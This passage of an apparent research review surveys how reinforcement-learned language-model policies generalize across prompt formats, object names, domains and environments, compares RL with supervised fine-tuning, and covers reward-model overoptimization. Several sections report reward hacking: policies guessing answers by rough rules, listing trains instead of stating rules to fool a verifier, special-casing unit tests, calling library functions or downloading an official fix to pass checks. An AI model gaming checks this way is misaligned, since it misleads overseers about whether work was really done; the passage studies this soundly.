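Aissi and colleagues added a *contrastive loss* to bring the representations of the same situation closer together. Let *z*ᵢ(*s*) be the representation of situation *s* in format *i*, and let *s*′ be a different situation. The loss for a pair of formats *i* and *j* is

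$$C_{ij} = \max\left(0,\;\lVert z_i(s)-z_j(s)\rVert^2-\lVert z_i(s)-z_i(s')\rVert^2+1\right)$$

averaged over situations from the agent's own episodes. If the squared distance is 2 between two formats of one situation and 0.5 between two situations in one format, the loss is 2.5. If the distances are the other way round, the loss is zero. To lower the loss, the model has to make a change of format matter less than a change of situation. The full training objective adds half the average of this loss over all pairs of formats to the ordinary PPO loss. The agent still acts only on prompts in the line-by-line format, and the other formats enter only through the contrastive loss.

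| Training | 78M model, TWC-Medium | 780M model, TWC-Medium | 780M model, BabyAI-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| One format | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| All four formats | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| One format with contrastive loss | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The table gives the average success rate across formats for Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters. Even training on a single format greatly improved the agents' average success rate across all formats. The contrastive loss did best in the household task, but in the grid task with the larger model it did slightly worse than training on all four formats.

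The contrastive loss had its clearest advantage on a fifth format that the agents had never seen, where the smallest model succeeded in 92% of episodes with the loss and 77% after training on all four formats. The loss also improved answers to questions about the household environment. Accuracy at counting objects rose to 52%, compared with 25% after training on all four formats and 13% after training on one. The method needs several versions of the same situation, so someone has to write the alternative formats before training starts.

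### Synonyms for familiar objects

Changing the vocabulary can do more harm than changing the layout. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions of ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, in 29 ways (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*). The success rate of an agent trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for long tasks, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Models without this training also did worse. Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model using only a prompt, fell from 80.7% to 63.8%.

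The table shows success rates, in percent, by whether the rewriting kept the object names, added a description to them ("hardcover book") or replaced them with synonyms ("novel").

| Model | Names unchanged | Description added | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GiGPO | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |

Training raised success by 67 points with the original names but by only 8 with synonyms, so most of the gain did not carry over to new names. The trained agent was still better than its base model in every column, which means training had not destroyed an ability the base model had.

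The trained agents still knew what the words meant. When Kim and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models a synonym and a full list of object labels, the models picked the right label nearly 80% of the time, with or without reinforcement learning. During the task, however, trained agents given the object's original name took it at more than 90% of the steps where they could see it, compared with only 20% to 56% when given a synonym.

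An agent looking for a "novel" sees a book and cannot know whether an unopened drawer holds something labeled "novel". In training, the instruction always used the environment's own label, so waiting for an exact match never reduced the agent's reward. Kim and colleagues tested a program that compares the user's word with the labels seen so far and substitutes the closest one when a better match seems unlikely to appear. The substitution raised the GiGPO agent's success rate with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without further training.

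Some changes of wording do almost no harm. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learned to complete computer tasks without using more permissions than it needed. The agent was trained with a long prompt full of reminders. When the prompt was cut to one line, its rate of safe success went from 97.63% to 97.39%, while the base model's fell from 61.65% to 57.95%. The tasks stayed the same, so the agent only had to do without reminders of behavior it had already learned. An unfamiliar name for an object is harder, because the agent has to connect it with something in the environment.

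### Right answers from rough rules

A policy can also find a shortcut in the problem itself, such as a rough rule that often gives the right final answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) looks for such rules in two problems where a program can check the whole solution. In *activity scheduling*, the policy gets a list of start and finish times and must choose as many activities as possible without overlaps. In the *longest increasing subsequence* problem, it gets a list of numbers and must pick the longest set that increases when read in order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is the last three numbers and the answer is 3. A policy that has learned that lists of five numbers often have an answer near 3 can earn the reward without finding those three numbers.

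Alam and Rastogi kept only problems with exactly one best solution. Their program goes through each number list from left to right and records, at each position, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there and the number of ways to form it. It discards the list if there is more than one longest increasing subsequence overall. For schedules, it counts solutions similarly, by comparing the best schedule that includes an activity with the best one that leaves it out. A unique solution gives the checker one list of items to compare with the policy's list, and a policy that guesses the right number will seldom also list the right items.

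They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on problems whose lengths differed from those in training. The table gives the share of problems on which the most common response among 256 samples was correct.

| Problem and reward | Right number | Right items |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, base model | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Scheduling, reward for the number | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Scheduling, reward for the exact items | 0.74 | 0.72 |
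| Subsequence, reward for the number | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Subsequence, reward for the exact items | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In scheduling, rewarding only the number also taught the policy to find many of the right activities. In the subsequence problem, the same reward led to many right numbers but few right solutions, and the policy stopped writing reasoning within a few updates. A small bonus for including reasoning kept the responses long. Nearly all of them then contained Python code, but the policy did not work through the code to reach its answer.

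Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the policy's numerical answers from simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. The features explained none of the variation in the base model's answers, but 74% to 87% of the variation in the trained policies' answers. However, some of the features were approximate solutions to the problem, so even a policy that solved every list correctly would give predictable answers. The gap between how often the policy got the number right and how often it got the items right is better evidence that it relied on rough rules.

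The written reasoning could also be misleading when the solution was right. The standard method for scheduling first sorts the activities by finishing time, and the trained policies' responses often began with a list labeled as sorted. Even with a reward for the exact items, the list was fully correct in only about 2% of responses. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does not reliably determine the schedule. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because two activities in the wrong order can make the list incorrect without changing the best schedule.

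Rewarding the sorting step directly taught the policy to submit the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The policy could still recover if training switched to rewarding the right number after ten of these updates, but after thirty it no longer improved, even on the training problems.

Rewarding the exact items worked better because a rough guess at the number was no longer rewarded. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) closed off a different shortcut by renaming objects. Models had to find a rule such as "trains with a red car go east", but some models trained with RLVR just listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes a check on the original trains but fails when the checker gives every train a new name, while a correct rule passes both checks. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only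 in the checker. The copy whose checker kept the original names increasingly earned rewards for answers that failed after renaming, but the copy whose checker used new names did not.

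## Transfer to new difficulty levels, domains and environments

Gains from reinforcement learning carry over well to harder tasks of the same kind, but much less reliably to new subjects or to environments with different commands. All three changes take a policy further from its training set than rewording a prompt or renaming an object, which leaves the underlying task the same.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

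In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items. The other two environments are ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks, and BabyAI, a grid world. All scores are averages over eight attempts per test task.

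The team classified tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them, then trained separate agents on each group. The table shows the larger model's percentage scores on hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
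| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, which is 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. The share was about as high in ALFWorld and BabyAI, but only 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Much of what the agents learned was probably how to operate the environment, which is the same for easy and hard tasks. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the smaller model needed 4.19 turns per episode instead of 10.76.

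Xi and colleagues report that hard tasks generally make better training material because they produce more varied failures and longer exploration. Across all test tasks, this held in four of the five environments for the larger model, but in only two for the smaller one. The smaller model initially succeeded in 2.3% of attempts at hard TextCraft tasks, which left GRPO few successes to reinforce. They also favor training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten model-environment combinations.

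### New subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, studied transfer between mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers answering questions in medicine, law and finance and checking claims against tables. They compared 18 published models with their base models on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

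A few extreme cases dominate these averages. The mean difference between the two changes is 6.1 points, but the median is only about 2.5, and five of the 18 models did relatively better outside their training domains. Some gains also appear to come from fixing the output format. One coding model went from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, although its base model already specialized in code.

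The published models differ in their algorithms and training data, so Hu, Zhu and colleagues also trained three models themselves. They started each from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained it with GRPO for one epoch on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, a gap of about five points. The gap was about the same when they replaced GRPO with DAPO and when they used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base. But the Llama model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so a wide gap does not always mean that training made the model worse outside its domain.

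Transfer depended on the pair of subjects:

- Mathematics training helped with programming, and did so more consistently than programming training helped with mathematics. In their scaling study, Tan and colleagues saw almost no such gain.
- Neither mathematics nor programming training helped with knowledge-intensive questions. After mathematics training, the score on the financial benchmark fell from 52.0% to 44.7%.
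- Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics but lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks themselves, even though training reward rose by 71%.

The drop on the knowledge benchmarks shows that training and test questions can differ substantially even when they share a domain label. The training questions came from many subjects, while the tests concentrated on a few professions and on tables. Hu, Zhu and colleagues count these tests as in-domain, but under the definition used here they are out-of-distribution prompts. Results also varied within programming, where the programming model gained 14 points on BigCodeBench and lost 12 on HumanEval.

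Hu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the reasoning involved. They had one language model solve a sample of benchmark problems and another label every step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each kind of step in two domains, the Jeffreys divergence measures how much they differ:

$$J(p,q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

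The divergence *J* was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive reasoning, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning. The lowest value is consistent with the transfer between mathematics and programming. But *J* is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge-intensive reasoning helped with mathematics but not the reverse.

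The effects are also small compared with the variation between experiments. The base model scored 84.2% on MATH-500, while two models each trained for one epoch of GRPO on mathematics scored 87.1% and 72.6%. That 14.5-point difference, whether it comes from the training or the evaluation, is several times larger than the average gains and losses in the study.

### New environments

An agent that moves to a new environment may have to learn new commands as well as a new subject. Xi and colleagues tested every agent in the four environments where it had not trained. The table has a row for each 7-billion-parameter agent and a column for each test environment.

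| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
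| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, these agents gained 41.5 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Training in WebShop gave this model its largest average gain in other environments, 6.29 points, and raised its WebShop score by 72.56 points.

Transfer between some pairs of environments was much stronger than average. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details and picked them out of long result pages. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so transfer can be much stronger in one direction even when both environments involve search.

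Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. This would be a shortcut like relying on a familiar prompt format. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so the list cannot be the whole explanation.

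Xi and colleagues relate transfer to how environments differ in the background knowledge they require, the form of their observations and the actions they accept. Agents transferred most easily to TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little outside knowledge. Transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was harder, which the team attributes to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

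TextCraft is a problem for this account, because it also checks actions strictly and rewards only success. It matches ALFWorld on all five properties that the team recorded for each environment. One remaining difference is the number of command types, which is three in TextCraft and thirteen in ALFWorld. Five environments that differ in several ways at once are too few to show which property matters most.

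Agents also failed in different ways depending on where they were trained. A language model sorted the failed episodes into eight types. In WebShop, agents trained there contradicted or forgot their earlier steps in 4.3% of failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In one SearchQA episode, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search, much as the FashionMNIST agent repeated its wrong guess. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

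### One environment after another

Training in a second environment did little damage to what an agent had learned in the first. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. Its score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during training in the second. The largest loss was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

The team also says that agents first trained elsewhere did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there. In its detailed results, however, the agents with earlier training did better in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and their average score was 2.3 points lower.

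The second stage had larger effects on environments the agent never trained in. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI lowered this to 23.0. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, but one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI, which gives detailed feedback, creates a progression from easy to hard.

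They then trained agents in all five environments, one after another. In the few orders they tried, the agents ended up performing about as well as one trained on a random mixture of all the tasks, although they forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA than of the others. All of these agents had trained in every test environment by the end, so the result is evidence that they retain skills, but not that they transfer them to unfamiliar environments.

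### Supervised fine-tuning as the alternative

Weak transfer matters less for the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning if supervised fine-tuning transfers no better. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of the two, favored reinforcement learning. It used policies based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts were tested on news articles, and policies trained to follow instructions were tested on instructions with several steps. GPT-4 judged their outputs against reference answers.

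RLHF policies did better than supervised ones on new inputs, particularly when the inputs differed more from the training data. But their outputs were much less varied when sampled 16 times on the same prompt. This was an early measurement of the loss of variety that later studies of RLVR tracked with Pass@k.

The best-known version of the claim is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The team trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

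One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow street directions. The model's commands were compass directions in training and terms such as "left" and "right" in the test. In further tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed.

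| Change at test time | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New navigation commands, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New navigation commands, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
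| Cities other than New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except for new navigation commands, where they are percentages of correct steps. In every row, reinforcement learning improved on the starting point and supervised training fell below it.

The improvement was larger when the policy received more feedback. During reinforcement learning, a checking program responded to each answer and the policy could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed one attempt, accuracy with new card values rose by 0.48 points. With ten attempts and the same amount of computation, it rose by 5.99 points.

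### The role of the training data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed supervised training's failure to generalize to training prompts that always stated the same rule. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore that sentence without making more mistakes. They tested this by stating a new rule in the prompt while still scoring answers under the old one. In most cases, the supervised models did about as well as on ordinary tasks, so they could still solve the puzzles but were applying the old rule.

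Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the rule during training. They used several sets of card values, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban they replaced the names of the four moves with random words. Supervised models then followed unseen rules much better. Harder puzzles, such as larger Sokoban grids, were a separate problem. Training on answers alone transferred poorly to them, but including written reasoning in the examples helped considerably. Supervised training with both varied rules and written reasoning matched or beat the reinforcement-learning baselines.

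The written reasoning came from a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and the team kept only its correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can pass on a skill that reinforcement learning produced, but not that supervised training could have produced the skill without reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and tries to close the generalization gap by filtering the supervised examples.

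### An early peak in supervised training

Chu and colleagues drew their conclusion from supervised models that had trained for a long time. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested checkpoints throughout the supervised stage. Accuracy under the new card values peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Loss on held-out prompts also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed this drop in accuracy. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the lost accuracy but rarely exceeded the early peak.

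An earlier paper by an overlapping team, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives figures for two models:

| Accuracy with new card values | Early peak | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of hands out of 234. If that was the size of the test, the number of hands the Qwen model got right fell by only six and then rose by six, which could be chance. The Llama model's number fell by 20 and then rose by 15, which is less likely to be chance. Choosing the peak by its test score also makes supervised training look slightly better than it is.

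Recovery worked only from certain checkpoints. For Llama, these were checkpoints where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin, Luan and colleagues explain that PPO needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. The range did not fully apply to Qwen trained with GRPO. Reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, but from checkpoint 1,300, where the model solved 61% of hands under the training rule, it lowered accuracy under the new rule from 18.0% to 8.6%.

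The team also tried a more realistic sequence of supervised training on worked reasoning followed by DAPO on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after the supervised stage and rose to 54.6% after DAPO. The 55.3% peak appears to be from the model before any fine-tuning, because the peak scores match those listed for the base model. On the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, the model went from 67.1% to 65.7% and then to 71.4%, but on instruction following it fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and recovered only to 52.3%.

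Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage did not protect other skills. After 400 steps of GRPO applied directly to the same Qwen model, its mathematics scores rose slightly, but its safety score fell from 74.5% to 6.5% and its score on the science test GPQA fell from 33.9% to 15.2%. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25%, so the model had probably often stopped giving answers in a readable form.

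A good supervised checkpoint remains an advantage after reinforcement learning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a supervised method that preserves more of the pretrained model's weight structure. After DAPO, models trained this way had the best average scores on out-of-distribution benchmarks, although models that started from weaker supervised checkpoints often improved more.

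### What each comparison holds fixed

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they keep different things constant.

| Study | Held fixed | Also differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Base model and test inputs | RLHF starts from the supervised policy and adds human preference data |
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, training rule and computation | Only reinforcement learning practices on its own attempts with a checker's feedback |
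| Lin and colleagues | Tasks and test variants | Supervised training gets varied rules and reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning |
| Jin, Luan and colleagues | The supervised run that both sides start from | Reinforcement learning adds training, and the supervised peak is chosen by test score |
| Hu, Zhu and colleagues, own models | Base model, algorithm and number of problems | Subject of the training problems |
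| Xi and colleagues | Base models and algorithm | Environment and number of training tasks, from 444 in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA |

Chu and colleagues' experiments support only the claim that, with one unchanging rule and a shared starting point, prolonged supervised training destroys the ability to follow a new rule and reinforcement learning does not. Training on varied rules or stopping earlier can remove much of that difference. A fair comparison would give both methods the same varied prompts and choose both checkpoints by the same criterion, without using the final test. The studies by Hu, Zhu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues trained no supervised models for comparison, so they show that transfer from reinforcement learning is often weak, but not that supervised training would transfer better.

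## Overfitting to one particular reward function

Most of the policies described so far trained on a correct or nearly correct reward and failed when the tasks changed. A reward can also be wrong on the training tasks. Training then raises the score faster than it improves the outputs, and the proxy gap widens. If training continues long enough, the outputs can get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

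A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, so it overrates some outputs and underrates others. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the optimizer reinforces it either way. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will score about 4.6 above average, but only about half of that will come from true quality, and the rest will be error.

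In this example true quality still rises with the score, though only half as fast. It would fall only if the reward model's errors got worse as the policy moved away from the outputs that the model was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes most of the decline it measured to this effect. In the paper's example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where extra text helps.

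### The scaling law of 2022

Human judgments cost too much to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy with PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

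They expressed the results in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved, in units called nats. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the formula gives these values:

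| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

The score peaks near *d* = 10.3 and falls back to zero near *d* = 28. In general, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b*), which is always about 2.7 times as far. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to *d*, so it can't be used to detect the peak.

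Larger reward models had a smaller *b* and almost the same *a*. Small changes in *b* have large effects. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak's position from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

More comparisons also helped. One pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better true score, while four passes over the original set gave the same score as one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

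Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the true score. It affected the true score much as stopping training earlier would. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Later tests of the law

The true score also rises and then falls under direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the 2022 formula to such policies, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the result supports the general shape more than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did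 not remove the overoptimization, so length was not the only cause.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models and reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree. With a single reward model, a KL penalty prevented the decline in true score only at a weight of 0.2, which also made the final score considerably lower. This agrees with the earlier finding that the penalty mainly keeps the policy from moving far from its starting point.

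The 2022 study found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that a policy within *K* nats of its starting model, trained with *M* comparisons, can improve true quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality among outputs and *p* is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true quality is normally distributed and independent between outputs. While *K* is small, the bound grows with the square root of *K*, like the early part of the 2022 curve. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving farther cannot raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons moves that limit by at most 0.7 nats, so extra data makes longer training safe only very slowly.

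To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 outputs per prompt and picked the one with the highest proxy score. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* fit the best true score very closely (R² of 0.992), but log *M* fit nearly as well (0.990), and √*M* fit much worse (0.803). They tested only selecting and reweighting sampled outputs, not training a policy. The limits in nats do not carry over directly to PPO, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement.

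### Judging images and videos with a second scorer

Developers of image and video generators often check for overoptimization with *cross-reward evaluation*, in which they train on one scorer and judge the results with others. If a generator has learned the peculiarities of its training scorer, its scores from the others should stop improving or fall.

In *VARD*, Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) ran both this test and an ordinary test on unseen prompts. VARD fine-tunes diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. It trains a network to predict the final reward from an unfinished picture, uses that prediction to guide every step, and adds a KL penalty.

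For the test on unseen prompts, the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, a learned model of human preferences, and also used HPSv2 to score the results. The average score rose from 0.270 to 0.359 with VARD and to 0.358 with VARD without its KL penalty. Most of the other methods also scored well above the original model. The improvement therefore carried over to new prompts, but because the same model was used for training and testing, the test cannot reveal a gap between HPSv2 scores and actual human preferences.

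Dai and colleagues found this overfitting in a cross-reward test, in which they trained generators on three scorers other than HPSv2 and judged them with HPSv2. Without a KL penalty, high training rewards often came with much lower HPSv2 scores. The effect was strongest for Aesthetic Score, which does not measure whether the picture matches the prompt. That run used only 45 animal prompts, so the small training set may have contributed. In one example, a generator trained for 500 steps without a penalty produced texture-like noise instead of the painting described in the prompt.

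VARD with its penalty reached the highest HPSv2 scores while its training reward stayed moderate. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so the comparison included early checkpoints of the runs without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty did more than stop training early, contrary to the 2022 result for language models. But HPSv2 is also a learned scorer, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that HPSv2 shares with the training scorer.

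*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares scorers for training Wan2.1, a video generator, on about 5,000 captions. It evaluates the results with VBench-2.0, a benchmark that combines many separate measures and that its makers calibrated against human ratings. Of the training scorers, PickScore is based on preferences between still images and VideoAlign on preferences between videos. The Diffusion-DRF method instead asks a general vision-language model several questions about each video.

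| Training reward | VBench-2.0 overall | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.99 | 53.79 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 49.64 | 52.4 |
| Questions to a vision-language model | 55.38 | 54.58 | 64.4 |

These figures are for each method's best checkpoint, so they understate the harm from longer training. The run trained on PickScore deteriorated early, while the one trained on VideoAlign improved at first and then declined. The run trained on the question-based reward also collapsed after about 3,000 steps, so that reward only delayed overoptimization.

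A smaller experiment tuned the generator on a single prompt for 100 steps. With PickScore or VideoAlign as the reward, the video changed style or became visibly distorted and still did not match the prompt. With the question-based reward, it matched the prompt without distortion. The evidence is only a handful of example videos, but the result contrasts with the language models that improved for over 1,000 steps on one maths problem. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, a learned score can nearly always go higher, so training keeps changing the video after it stops improving. The video methods also follow the scorer's gradient directly instead of comparing sampled outputs, so they may exploit the scorer's weaknesses sooner.

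### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

A program that checks answers can also reward wrong ones. For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run the policy's program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. An incorrect program that produces the expected outputs for those inputs earns the full reward.

A gap in the tests lets the same wrong program pass every time, whereas random errors in the reward tend to average out because the checker will probably judge the next attempt correctly. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution.

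Zhang measured the effect of such gaps on training by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward, while the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both sets had five runs of 400 steps and were otherwise identical. Zhang specified the main analyses before collecting the data.

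The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But models trained on the weak tests did almost as well on held-out tasks as models trained on the strong tests when both were scored with the strong tests. The difference was 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

The reason seems to be that the models never learned to exploit the gaps. The share of wrong programs that passed was at its usual level from the first steps and did not grow, even in runs twice as long. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. Some of the others failed because the tests were faulty. Two other small models gave similar overall results.

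The finding may not extend to larger models or longer tasks. Zhang cites a study of long coding tasks by Zhao and colleagues, where the gap between passing the checks and being correct widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where systematic errors deliberately planted in the checker could make training collapse. The damage depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted, not just on how many.

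### Special-casing and whether it carries over

*Special-casing* means deliberately writing code to fit the tests, as opposed to passing them by luck. Suppose the tests for a function that recognizes prime numbers use only the inputs 7, 9 and 13. A program can pass by returning "yes" for 7 and 13 and "no" for everything else, without checking whether a number is prime. Memorizing these three answers is useless on other tasks, but a policy that learns to find and special-case a task's tests can do so wherever the tests are visible.

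Policies have found other ways around tests. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write custom kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. Some passed the tests by calling ready-made functions from the PyTorch library instead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that downloads the official fix for a bug.

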